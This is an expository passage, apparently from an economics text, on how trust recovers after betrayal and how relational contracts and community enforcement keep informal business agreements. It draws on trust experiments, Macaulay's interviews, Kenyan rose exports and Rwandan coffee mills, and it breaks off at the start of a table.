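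Roberts and colleagues think people avoid trusting again after a betrayal partly because it feels bad, and partly because they treat each partner as a sample of everyone in the same position. When the partner was an algorithm, people's trust did not fall even if it kept all their money. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe an earlier experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, in which people would accept a lottery with a 37 per cent chance of winning but wanted a 54 per cent chance that a human partner would be trustworthy. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion, though a later study reproduced the result only in part. In our example, if being cheated hurt the buyer as much as losing an extra 4, the buyer would need a 55 per cent chance that the seller was honest before prepaying, up from 44 per cent.

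The spillover onto other partners matters for trade because an honest supplier may have to deal with a buyer whom somebody else cheated. The supplier may then need several good deliveries to earn the trust that a newcomer would ordinarily start with.

### Distrust stops the evidence

Once the buyer of fire-door hinges stops ordering, they learn nothing more about the supplier, so their belief that the supplier is honest stays at 20 per cent even if the bad batch was an accident. Mistaken trust, by contrast, corrects itself, because the buyer keeps ordering and eventually gets cheated.

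Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this makes people too pessimistic about others. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 people each had €7.50, which they could keep or hand to a stranger. If they handed it over, the stranger received €30 and could return half or keep everything. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided about each. They expected 52 per cent to share the money, but 80 per cent did. Dunning and colleagues report similar gaps in two other studies, in which 79 and 90 per cent of partners returned money.

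Some participants learned how a stranger had behaved only if they had trusted that stranger, as in ordinary life. Others learned about every stranger, including those they had refused. The second group's estimate of how many strangers were trustworthy rose to 71 per cent, and they handed over the money 70 per cent of the time. The first group stayed more cynical.

A buyer who refuses to deal after a breach should therefore look for other evidence, such as the supplier's record with other customers. The supplier can also make ordering again less risky. If the supplier of fire-door hinges agrees to pay half the damage from any bad batch, the buyer's loss falls from 70 to 35. The buyer then needs only a 78 per cent chance of a sound batch to order again, and the chance after one failure is still 83 per cent.

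### Why the cause of a breach matters

In our example, honest types fail by accident 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that opportunists have accidents just as often and cheat deliberately in another 15 per cent of deliveries. Two in five of the bad batches that the buyer might receive are then accidents, and the rest are deliberate. If the buyer learns that a bad batch was an accident, the chance that the supplier is honest stays at 50 per cent, since accidents happen equally to both types. If it was deliberate, the chance falls to zero. A buyer who doesn't know the cause is left with the weighted average of the two, which is the 20 per cent we calculated.

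Admitting fault can help a supplier accused of sloppy work but hurt one accused of cheating. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) found this pattern in a hiring experiment, which Schweitzer and colleagues describe in a paper on repairing trust. Participants played a manager deciding whether to hire someone and watched a recorded interview. The candidate was accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job, and either apologized or denied it. Participants trusted the candidate more after an apology if the accusation was incompetence, but more after a denial if it was dishonesty.

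However, a denial is less effective when there is strong evidence against it. If a supplier blames the carrier and the buyer learns that this was a lie, the buyer no longer has any doubt about the cause.

### Can good conduct restore trust?

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, measured the damage that lying adds. They had 262 people, almost all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Money passed grew to $18, and the partner chose how much to return. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance, so that for every player the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

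Before the first two rounds, half the players also received messages in which the partner promised to return $12. Before the third round, some players received an apology, some a promise to return $9 in every round from then on, some both, and some neither.

At first, the lies got players to pass the money more often. Among players who got no message before the third round, those whose partner lied passed it about 72 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 46 per cent for the others. The estimated long-run rate of passing, after enough good rounds, was 89 per cent for players whose partner had taken the money without lying and 52 per cent for players whose partner had lied.

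Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust can recover after bad conduct but never fully recovers after bad conduct combined with deception. They give much the same explanation as our example, that the lie made it clear the partner had meant to take the money. But players saw only four good rounds before the last round was announced, and the long-run figures come from a curve fitted to those rounds. The experiment shows that trust recovers much more slowly after a lie, but "never" is an extrapolation.

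The design also favored recovery, as the researchers acknowledge. Even when players kept their money, they learned what the partner would have returned. A real buyer who stopped ordering would not have this information, so the 89 per cent figure is probably too high for most trade.

A partner who lied would have earned about $9 more over the first two rounds than one who didn't. Over the next four rounds the liar would have earned about $8 less, because fewer players passed their money, and after that about $3.30 less per round. The liar would have fallen behind in the seventh round, so lying pays only for someone who doesn't expect the relationship to last.

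### Promises, apologies and compensation

Players in this experiment responded to the promise, although a calculating player might have ignored it because it was free to send. Without earlier lies, the promise raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. Its effect then shrank to nothing as good rounds accumulated, because players who had received no promise came to trust the partner as well. The promise therefore sped up the recovery but did not change the final level of trust. After earlier lies, the promise added only about 7 points in the third round, presumably because players who had seen two broken promises had little faith in a third.

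The apology alone had no significant effect. It consisted only of an admission ("I really screwed up") and regret at having tried to take so much. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that it offered no restitution or explanation. The partner also admitted taking the money on purpose, and Kim's results suggest that apologies are poorly suited to deliberate breaches.

Other experiments found more benefit from apologies. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, Kevin Gibson, William Bottom and Keith Murnighan (1999) found that apologies and offers of penance both helped restore cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) reports that Bottom and colleagues (2002) compared the two remedies again and found that even a simple apology could be very effective. But an apology could also backfire. When a partner defected after a long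 run of cooperation and wrote that they were sorry but "couldn't help seeing the possibilities", people reacted more angrily than they did to the defection alone.

Compensation should be more convincing than an apology because some suppliers won't pay it. A payment of 8, like the free delivery a cheat owes before normal trade resumes, is worth making only for a supplier whose δ is at least 4/9. Paying is therefore evidence that the supplier values future business, which is often all the buyer needs to know. It isn't evidence of good character, since a patient opportunist would pay too.

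### Is an early breach worse than a late one?

If the buyer's beliefs follow the odds calculation above, one bad batch and 20 good ones leave the same belief in any order. Lount and colleagues tested whether the timing of a failure matters to people. In two experiments, 138 and then 108 students played a prisoner's dilemma against what they thought was another student. According to Medical Xpress' *Restoring trust harder when it is broken early in relationship* (2009), each player got $24 if both cooperated and $12 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $30 and the other player got $6, so g and ℓ were both 0.5.

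The partner was in fact a computer that either never defected or defected twice in a row, in rounds 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. After that it cooperated in all 30 remaining rounds. The researchers told the students when ten rounds were left. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in those ten rounds.

| When the computer defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
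| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69 | 61 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77 | 82 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92 | 86 |
| Never | 88 | 83 |

Students whose partner defected at the start cooperated least and thought worst of that partner, even after 20 cooperative rounds in a row. In the second experiment, their opinion of the partner right after the breach statistically accounted for their lower cooperation, while their anger did not. Lount and colleagues conclude that first impressions are especially hard to change.

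The ranking could also come from the number of cooperative rounds each group had seen. When the last ten rounds began, students in the first row had seen 20, those in the second row 25 and those in the third row 30. With the honest types and opportunists of our example, those records would make the partner 66, 82 and 92 per cent likely to be honest, which gives the same ranking without any special weight on first impressions. An experiment that gave every group the same number of cooperative rounds would separate the two explanations.

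Cooperation returned quickly after later breaches, usually within five rounds. But in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, students who had experienced any breach cooperated less than those who had not. In the first experiment, the rate was 62 per cent without a breach and about 50 per cent after an immediate or a late one. The difference was significant only when the researchers pooled both experiments and used a one-sided test. If the difference is real, it fits the distinction between a partner's incentives and character, because a run of good rounds persuades people that the partner will cooperate while it is in the partner's interest, but leaves them doubting what the partner would do otherwise.

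In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Bottom and colleagues found that a defection after 15 cooperative rounds provoked more emotion and reduced cooperation more than one after five. Lount and colleagues reply that the earlier study included no breach at the very start, but this doesn't explain why later breaches did less harm than earlier ones in Lount and colleagues' own data.

Initial trust may explain some of the variation. Vogt, Watabe and Komiya (2014), in *When Trust Backfires*, studied early and late defections in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They measured participants' initial trust, prompted some to be more trusting and others less, and compared Americans with Japanese. People with low initial trust were more likely than people with high initial trust to tolerate an early defection, but less likely to tolerate a late one.

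This makes sense if people with low trust expect everyone to be cautious at first. If 40 per cent of honest partners and 60 per cent of opportunists hold back in the first deal, an early defection lowers the chance that a partner is honest only from 50 to 40 per cent. Once a relationship has formed, honest partners no longer have a reason to hold back, and a defection looks much more like cheating. People with high trust expect cooperation from the first deal, so an early defection disappoints them more. That may be part of why an immediate breach did so much harm in the experiments by Lount and colleagues, where all the students had first read a short text on the benefits of cooperation. This can't settle the disagreement with Bottom and colleagues, because their participants had read a longer version of the same text.

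## How do firms keep agreements that no court enforces?

Firms, unlike the players in those experiments, can sue a partner who lets them down, but they seldom do. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, most of them connected with manufacturers in Wisconsin. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers questioned about disputes had ever taken a contract case through a trial, and only seven had been in a dispute in which both sides had lawyers. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," one purchasing agent said.

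Many firms were just as casual about making contracts. A buyer would send an order with terms in small print on the back, the seller would accept on a form with conflicting terms, and a clerk would file both. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of them, the two sides had not agreed on terms or had no binding contract. Buyer and seller almost always agreed on the goods and the price, so the lack of agreement on other terms mattered only if something went wrong.

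Businesspeople often ignored their legal rights. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus the lost profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when the lawyer called a cancellation a breach of contract.

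Macaulay found several reasons why this worked. Buyers could test most products, and customs of the trade settled much that the order form left out. Salespeople disliked facing angry customers, so they put pressure on their own factories. A salesperson and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Above all, both firms wanted more business with each other. People used the law mainly when they no longer had that reason to cooperate, as when a carmaker cancelled a dealer's franchise and left the dealer with a showroom lease and with tools that fitted no other make.

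Macaulay called his study preliminary, and its sample was neither random nor varied. It included many machinery makers but no producers of food or textiles. In interviews published in 2016, Gillian Hadfield and Iva Bozovic found that firms working on innovations also relied little on courts, but wrote detailed contracts, referred to them and took legal advice about them. Macaulay's finding that firms make little use of courts therefore seems to hold more widely than his finding that they are careless with paperwork.

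### What good faith adds to a contract

No contract covers everything. People can't foresee every event, and arguing about unlikely ones can cost more than it saves or even lose the sale. Courts also can't enforce some terms because a judge can't check whether they were met. If a buyer says that flowers arrived wilted and the grower says that they left fresh, a judge can't tell whether the grower broke a clause requiring fresh flowers.

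If a buyer orders outdoor hinges without specifying the metal, a supplier acting in good faith would choose one that survives rain, or call to ask. American commercial law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, so the buyer might win in court if the supplier sent hinges that rust, but the case would probably cost more than the hinges.

Good faith also limits what the buyer may demand. Suppose a flood closes the supplier's road for a week and the contract allows the buyer to refuse late goods. A buyer who doesn't need the hinges yet but refuses them because the price has fallen follows the contract but exploits the flood. Some of Macaulay's business people distrusted detailed contracts because they feared that each side would do only what the document required. They welcomed some vagueness because it let them adjust a deal to circumstances.

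Vague terms give a dishonest partner room to argue about what was agreed, so the agreement lasts only if both sides expect to gain more from the relationship than from exploiting the vagueness.

### How large a promise can be

Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when both sides keep it because the future relationship is worth more than the gain from breaking it. The supplier in the repeated game already faced this tradeoff. Relational contract theory adds payments that the partners can vary with performance, which makes honesty possible at a lower δ.

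In the prepaid deal, only the supplier can cheat. Sound goods cost the supplier 6 more to send than junk and are worth 18 more to the buyer. At δ = 0.25, future trade is worth 10 × 0.25/0.75, or about 3.3, to the supplier, so it cheats to save the 6. If the buyer instead pays 3 less in advance and promises a bonus of 3 once the goods prove sound, cheating still saves the supplier 6 but forfeits the bonus. The net gain of 3 is less than the value of future trade, so the supplier delivers. The buyer then pays the bonus, because withholding it would save 3 but lose future trade also worth about 3.3.

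Without the bonus, the supplier needed a δ of 0.375. The bonus helps because the buyer's fear of losing the relationship now supports the agreement too. The two traders together earn 20 a month more than they would apart, so honesty is possible as long as

6 ≤ 20 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.23.

Clive Bull showed in 1987 that employers may pay bonuses that no court could make them pay, because they want to keep their workers. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, look back on their 1989 proof that, in general, whether such an agreement can last depends on the total the two sides would lose by parting. A suitable bonus can make up for any division of that total, provided each side still earns at least as much as it would elsewhere.

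Jonathan Levin (2003) extended the theory to cases in which one side can't see the other's costs or effort. The surplus over separation is what the two earn together in a year, less what they would earn apart. A yearly bonus is believable only if

bonus ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × yearly surplus over separation.

Suppose two firms together earn $100,000 a year more than they would apart. Either can credibly promise a bonus of up to $400,000 if the yearly δ is 0.8, but only up to $100,000 if it is 0.5. A firm that might close next year therefore can't motivate anyone with a large promise, even a sincere one.

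The limit affects the form of the bonus as well as its size. Levin found that when results are an imperfect measure of effort, the best scheme pays the full bonus if results reach a certain standard and no bonus otherwise. A sliding scale would spend part of the limited bonus on differences in results that are weak evidence of effort.

Partners who are too impatient to sustain the best quality may still sustain a lower one. Suppose the supplier could make a medium hinge that costs 2 more than junk and is worth 10 more to the buyer, for a joint gain of 16 a month. At δ = 0.15, the best hinge's joint gain of 20 supports a promise of only 3.5, too little to cover its cost of 6. The medium hinge's joint gain of 16 supports a promise of 2.8, which covers its extra cost of 2.

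All this assumes that both sides know what the relationship is worth. Halac (2012) studies the case where one of them doesn't. If the buyer has secretly found another source of hinges, the supplier may work for a bonus that the buyer no longer has a reason to pay.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, show that merging two firms also changes each side's temptation to break a promise. An independent supplier owns the hinges it makes and can sell them to someone else when prices rise. If the buyer owned the workshop, its manager couldn't do that, but the buyer could take the hinges and refuse to pay the manager's bonus. Whether two firms should merge may therefore depend on which promise is harder to keep.

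### A price worth protecting

A buyer's promise of a bonus is believable only if the buyer would be worse off without the supplier. A buyer who can find an equally good supplier tomorrow loses nothing by withholding the bonus, so the supplier must be the one with something to lose. MacLeod and Malcomson make this argument about jobs. Employers pay more than workers could get elsewhere when workers outnumber jobs, as Ford did with its five-dollar day, and rely on bonuses when workers are scarce.

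For goods, the equivalent of the high wage is a high price. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examine when a firm will keep its promises just to sell again to the same customers. Its price must be far enough above cost that losing future sales would hurt more than cheating would gain. If the supplier's profit on a sound batch is m, and junk would save 6, honesty pays when

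m ≥ 6(1 − δ)/δ.

| δ | Lowest profit per batch that keeps the supplier honest |
| --- | --- |
| 0.375 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |

The first row is the running example, in which δ was the lowest that could sustain honesty with a profit of 10. If competition drove the profit to zero, no δ below 1 would sustain honesty. A buyer who can't inspect the goods should therefore be suspicious of a price that barely covers the cost of making them well.

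Carl Shapiro argues in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that honest suppliers can earn more than their costs without new ones undercutting them, because newcomers must first pay for a reputation. Buyers who don't know a supplier will offer only the price of low-quality goods, so a newcomer who sends sound goods loses 6 on the first batch. At δ = 0.9, the later profit of 0.67 a month from the high price is worth 6 today. This only repays the early loss, so entering the market brings no overall gain.

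Klein and Leffler point out that advertising can serve the same purpose. A supplier that spends 6 on painting its name on a building gets a sign that is worthless without customers. The sign may give buyers no useful information about the hinges, but it shows that the supplier expects to sell them for some time.

Franchising poses a similar problem, because the owner of one branch keeps the money saved by not cleaning tables, while the rest of the chain bears part of the lost business. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, argues that these contracts work by giving the branch owner a stream of extra profit that would end with the franchise, rather than by measuring performance.

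### Do old partners really trust each other more?

*Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* (McMillan and Woodruff, 1999), an early study of a country where courts were of little help, found that manufacturers gave more credit to customers they had dealt with for longer. They also gave more to customers who would have trouble finding another supplier and so had more to lose by not paying.

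Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, interviewed the heads of 125 Indian software firms. Young firms more often had to accept a fixed price, so they bore the cost if a project ran over. Clients of older firms more often paid for the time the work took, which makes sense only if they trust the firm not to pad its hours.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) point out in *The Value of Relationships* that both studies compared different firms at one time. Good customers may keep their suppliers longer, and good software firms may survive longer, so the age of a relationship or firm could reflect quality that was there from the start. They therefore followed the same pairs of firms over several years, using customs records of every shipment of roses from Kenya.

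Kenyan growers sell roses through the Dutch auctions or directly to foreign wholesalers. The auction houses inspect the flowers and collect the money. Direct sales lack this protection, and roses wilt so quickly that nobody can prove afterwards what condition they arrived in. Of 74 growers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volume, quality or delivery dates. The parties usually agree on a constant price for the season, while auction prices rise and fall with demand.

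This difference in prices makes it possible to measure what a relationship is worth. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* gives the example of a grower who sells roses to a florist for $10,000 just before Valentine's Day, when the auction would have paid $25,000. The relationship must be worth at least $15,000 to the grower, who would otherwise have sent the roses to auction. It must also be worth at least $10,000 to the florist, who could have taken the roses and refused to pay. The two amounts add up to $25,000, the auction value of the roses. For each relationship, Macchiavello and Morjaria found the week of the season when the auction value of the roses sold was highest, since the relationship had survived at least that much temptation.

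They studied 189 relationships in which the partners had traded at least 20 times in 20 weeks. In the season before the election violence described below, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly revenue. It was worth at least 2.7 weeks' revenue to the buyer and 1.6 to the seller. These two minimums add up to more than 3.8, apparently because the calculation counted negative values for sellers as zero. All three are low estimates, since a partner who cheated might gain more than the value of one week's roses.

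If fear of cheating limits trade, a relationship worth $25,000 can support trade in 25,000 roses when each would fetch $1 at auction, but only 20,000 when each would fetch $1.25. The data fit this prediction. When the auction price in the peak week was unexpectedly 10 per cent higher, partners traded about 9 per cent fewer roses, so the total temptation to cheat hardly changed. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 15 per cent. Relationships were no more likely to end when auction prices were high. Partners seem to have reduced the order before cheating became too tempting.

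Relationships also became more valuable with age. When the number of past shipments doubled, the value of the relationship rose by about half. The rise still appeared when Macchiavello and Morjaria compared each relationship's value with its value in earlier seasons, using only relationships that lasted all three seasons. So it was not only a result of less valuable relationships being more likely to end.

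The basic theory of relational contracts doesn't predict this, because partners who know all about each other can do as well in the first season as in the tenth. Macchiavello and Morjaria add uncertainty about the seller. A reliable grower can always deliver, while an unreliable one sometimes has trouble with harvesting, cooling or transport, and at first neither side knows which kind the grower is. Each delivery makes both more confident, so they expect more from the relationship and can risk larger orders. The uncertainty is about the grower's competence, which a buyer of roses may care about as much as honesty.

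### Whom do sellers serve when they can't serve everyone?

In January 2008, a few weeks before Valentine's Day, violence broke out in parts of Kenya after a disputed presidential election. Growers in the affected regions were missing half their workers on average, and none of the 74 growers surveyed had expected the violence. They could keep up deliveries by housing threatened workers on or near the farm, hiring guards or sending fewer roses to auction, but each of these measures cost money.

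Sales to the auctions from those regions fell by about half, while deliveries to regular buyers fell by only about 16 per cent, even though the auctions were paying more than most regular buyers. After adjusting for differences between farms, the share of workers lost was about 40 percentage points higher among growers who sold only at auction than among those who sold only to regular buyers. Growers with regular buyers apparently gave up money to protect those relationships.

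In regions with violence, deliveries were most complete, relative to a normal week, for buyers who had received about 500 earlier shipments. They were less complete for newer and older partners. The age of a relationship made no such difference in regions without violence.

New relationships were worth little, so growers had little reason to make sacrifices for them. Somewhat older relationships were worth more, and the buyers were still making up their minds about the grower. With the oldest partners, a missed delivery did little harm because the grower already had an excellent reputation.

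A grower who can't serve everyone should therefore favor undecided buyers whose future orders are worth having. This goes against the common advice to look after the oldest customers first. It works only if those older customers know about the violence, since an unexplained failure to deliver would have been more damaging. The evidence that reliability falls in old relationships is also weaker than the evidence that it rises in new ones. Only about a quarter of the 94 relationships in the affected regions were past the peak, and some were older than the records show because the records began in 2004.

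The failures did have consequences. By the next season, 17 per cent of relationships in the affected regions had ended, compared with about 8 per cent elsewhere. Relationships in which the grower had delivered more were more likely to survive.

### Do courts and competitors help or hurt?

By punishing some cheating, courts reduce the temptation to cheat, which should make informal promises easier to keep. But they also make it safer to deal with strangers, so a cheat has less to lose when a relationship ends. MacLeod and Malcomson cite a 1995 paper by Klaus Schmidt and Monika Schnitzer showing that enforceable contracts can undo informal ones for a similar reason.

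The next table shows both effects for the supplier and the buyer. It varies whether a court makes a cheating supplier pay back 4 and whether each trader can earn 7 a month with someone else. The last column shows the lowest δ at which the two can keep an agreement with a bonus.

| Situation | Gain from cheating | Monthly surplus over separation | Lowest δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No court, no other partners | 6 | 20 | 0.23 |
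| No court, good alternatives | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Court, no other partners | 2 | 20 | 0.09 |
| Court and good alternatives | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |

If the court only improved the alternatives, it would harm the relationship. If it also removed most of the gain from cheating, the two effects would nearly cancel. People with good alternatives are better off if their relationship fails, so the highest δ in the table doesn't mark the worst place to do business.

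In a review of the literature, MacLeod concludes that better law can often raise total output. Written contracts can also help partners who never intend to sue. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe their work on how formal contracts between firms might make it easier to adapt informally as circumstances change. For example, if a contract gives the buyer the right to change delivery dates, the firms only need an informal agreement on how considerately the buyer will use that right.

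Competition can weaken relationships in the same way as the good alternatives in the table. Macchiavello and Morjaria later studied this among coffee mills in Rwanda, in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021). A mill there may supply a farmer with inputs before the harvest, and the farmer may deliver coffee and wait for part of the payment. No court enforces these agreements. If a rival mill opens nearby, the farmer can take inputs from one mill and sell to the other.

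Mills may open where farmers are already doing well, so a simple comparison would mislead. To separate the effect of competition from that of location, the two economists used an engineering model of where mills are best placed. Mills that faced more competition had fewer of these informal arrangements and performed worse. An additional competitor also reduced the total amount of coffee farmers sold to mills and left farmers worse off, even though they had more buyers.

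A formal contract doesn't remove the temptation to break an agreement if nobody can enforce it. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, studied coffee mills that had agreed before the harvest to sell at a fixed price. When the market price rose unexpectedly, more mills failed to deliver, and Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that about half of all defaults were deliberate. Contracts whose price moved with the market didn't have this problem. A buyer and a seller who expect large price swings may do better to share them than to rely on each other's loyalty.

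### How partners come to mean the same thing

Macaulay interviewed a lawyer who was sick of hearing clients say they could trust "old Max". The lawyer didn't doubt Max's honesty but thought Max and the client had never reached an agreement they both understood. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, call this lack of shared understanding the clarity problem, and distinguish it from the credibility problem of whether a partner will keep a promise.

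In one experiment, a buyer and a seller traded for a random number of rounds. Both knew that conditions would change after a few rounds, but not how. Before starting, each pair could discuss how to play and write a non-binding agreement. Later, before the change, the researchers showed them several possible changes and asked what their agreement required in each case and what they expected both sides to do. Then one of the changes took effect.

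Some pairs agreed on a rule that fitted only the conditions they knew, and a minority agreed on a broader principle. For our traders, a rule might be "steel hinges at 30 a batch" and a principle "whatever metal suits the job best, with the gain split equally". If the price of steel doubles, only the principle still helps.

Pairs with principles earned more after the change. They were no better at interpreting their agreement the same way, but they were more willing to do what it required, and each side's actions more often matched what the other expected.

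Careful people may both write principles and trade well, so the researchers tested whether the principles caused the success. They ran a second version that encouraged pairs to state a principle, and many more did. More pairs chose the most efficient quality immediately after the change. But they still disagreed about the price, some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, and the resulting conflicts prevented any lasting gain. The researchers suspect that many of these principles were less useful than the ones pairs had come up with on their own.

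A principle about quality is perhaps easier to share than one about price, because both sides gain from a larger total, whereas every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. A buyer and a supplier might therefore work through a few cases in advance, including how they would split a loss. MacLeod and Malcomson describe a related 1995 experiment in which Jordi Brandts and MacLeod recommended to players how to play. Players followed a recommendation when it was a stable equilibrium, even if another equilibrium would have paid everyone more. A bad custom can therefore last simply because everyone expects it.

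### When loyalty harms other people

Some of the practices that Macaulay described as ways of keeping suppliers reliable could also put rival suppliers at a disadvantage. Salespeople gave purchasing agents dinners and Christmas presents. A buyer's engineers, grateful for a supplier's help, might write specifications that only that supplier could meet. Even without such favors, a newcomer with a better product may never get a chance to prove it.

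Suppose the buyer earns 10 a month with the old supplier. A newcomer's hinges would be worth 13 a month if the newcomer is reliable, but the buyer thinks there is only an even chance of that and would lose 8 on a bad batch. One order from the newcomer is worth 2.5 on average, so trying it costs the buyer 7.5. If the newcomer proves reliable, the buyer gains an extra 3 in every later month. At δ = 0.9, an even chance of that gain is worth 13.5 today, which is more than 7.5, so the buyer should try the newcomer.

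But if the old supplier treats a single order elsewhere as a betrayal and leaves, the buyer also risks losing the old relationship, worth 90, with an even chance of having nothing to replace it. The buyer will then stay with the old supplier. The supplier's threat to leave keeps out a better competitor, much as a buyer's threat to leave keeps out shoddy goods. Some of Macaulay's firms avoided this problem by ordering the same item from two or more suppliers, though they did so mainly to keep one supplier's failure from stopping the assembly line.

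Cartels, too, can rely only on the value of future profits, because no court will enforce an illegal agreement to keep prices high. The steady orders, visible prices and long acquaintance that help a supplier and a buyer trust each other also help two suppliers collude to overcharge the buyer.

The buyer can make a cartel harder to sustain by ordering less often. As before, two equal suppliers who share the trade each month need a δ of at least 0.5 to resist undercutting each other. If the buyer instead awards a whole year's orders at once, undercutting gains a supplier twelve times as much and is punished only a year later, so the monthly δ must be at least 0.94. But annual orders also give the winner more reason to cheat. It can send junk for a year before losing any business, so it needs a monthly δ of 0.92 to stay honest, like the supplier of the rusting hinges.

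## How does a reputation reach people who have never dealt with you?

A supplier who sells to each buyer only once a year loses little by cheating any one of them. If the supplier's monthly δ is 0.9, next year's order from the same buyer has a weight of 0.9¹², or 0.28, which is below the 0.375 needed for honesty, so the supplier would cheat each buyer in turn. Twelve such buyers, one for each month, could keep the supplier honest by telling each other about bad deliveries, because next month's order would then be at risk.

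When people punish a cheat who never cheated them, economists call it community enforcement. To see how far the news has to travel, suppose the supplier meets a new buyer every month and each buyer has a chance s of having heard about any earlier cheating. Buyers who have heard don't buy. A supplier who cheats everyone earns 16 now and 16(1 − s) on average in each later month. Honesty earns 10 a month, so it pays when

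sδ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The left side was δ alone when there was only one buyer. At δ = 0.9, about 42 per cent of buyers must hear the news and act on it.

### What strangers need to know

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) proves that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct. Members don't need to know each other's full histories. In one version, which Duffy and Ochs (2008) describe in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, everyone refuses to cooperate with anyone labelled a cheat, and the label lapses after a fixed number of deals. Without the lapse, a community could accumulate so many cheats that honest members would rarely meet each other and would have little reason to protect their own labels.

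Kandori also asked what happens when traders know nothing about each other. Suppose four traders form new random pairs every month and can't tell whom they are facing. Each deals honestly until a partner cheats, and from then on cheats everyone. A single act of cheating then spreads through the group until nobody is honest, and the original cheat suffers with the rest. With our payoffs, this threat keeps all four honest if δ is at least 0.58, compared with 0.375 for a fixed pair. The threshold is higher because a cheat in a group of four has a two in three chance of finding another honest victim the next month.

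The victims also have to be willing to pass the cheating on. In the group of four they are, because a victim gains 6 by cheating the next honest partner, while holding back would preserve at best a one in three chance of cheating somebody later for 16. In a large community, a victim who knows that the cheating has barely begun may prefer to stay honest and slow it down. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that Kandori's result therefore requires a large enough loss from being cheated, and that the loss required in big communities is implausibly large.

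Glenn Ellison avoided this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. Everyone watches a public random signal, such as a lottery number, and on some draws the whole community returns to honesty. In the group of four with δ at 0.9, a 36 per cent chance of such an amnesty each month still deters cheating. Victims carry out the milder punishment because they have less to gain by withholding it.

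Ellison noted that a single "crazy" trader who always cheats would defeat the scheme, since an amnesty is useless if somebody immediately starts the cheating again. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that gossip and punishments aimed at individuals are essential once each person has even a small chance of being a habitual cheat. The scheme also fails when only sellers can cheat. A buyer cheated by one supplier still expects the next to be honest, so she gains nothing by refusing to buy, and news of the cheating spreads no further. Pei describes a solution by Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz, but it includes a long planned period in which all sellers cheat and buyers put up with it. Merchants seem unlikely to arrive at such a plan.

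### Why accidents hurt a community more than a pair

Even accurate records can mislead if they show that a deal failed but not whose fault it was. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a large population in which people see their new partner's past successes and failures. A deal can succeed only if both sides are honest, and sometimes it fails even then. After a failure, a trader may lose their good standing, and traders in good standing don't cooperate with those who have lost it. But refusing to cooperate causes another failure, which also goes on the record of the trader in good standing.

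They consider only equilibria in which partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both than another one open to them. If p is the chance that an honest deal succeeds, cooperation is then possible only when

p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)².

For g = 0.6 this is 0.9375. The table shows the highest average profit per deal that their formula allows with our payoffs. An honest deal is worth 10 on average, after allowing for accidents.

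| Chance that an honest deal succeeds | Highest average profit |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 9.7 |
| 97% | 9.0 |
| 95% | 8.0 |
| 93.75% | 6.4 |
| Less than 93.75% | 0 |

When a carrier ruined one batch in ten, the supplier and a single regular buyer could keep the supplier's average profit at 9.2 by pausing trade after each bad batch. The same carrier would end honest trade in this community. If g were only 0.3, however, the community could cooperate if at least 71 per cent of honest deals succeeded. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best at supporting low-stakes dealings, such as sharing advice or recommending people for jobs, and that high-stakes trade is better suited to lasting partnerships.

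### Strangers in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs tested whether people would use Kandori's threat. They had 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh play prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.9 chance of another round. Some kept the same partner throughout a match, while others were paired with a random member of their group in every round. With these payoffs, full cooperation was an equilibrium in both cases, even in a group of 30.

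Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, ran a similar test at Purdue University with a 0.95 chance of another round and a weaker temptation to defect (g was 1/3 instead of 1). The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in both experiments.

| Experiment | Group size | What players knew or could do | Cooperation |
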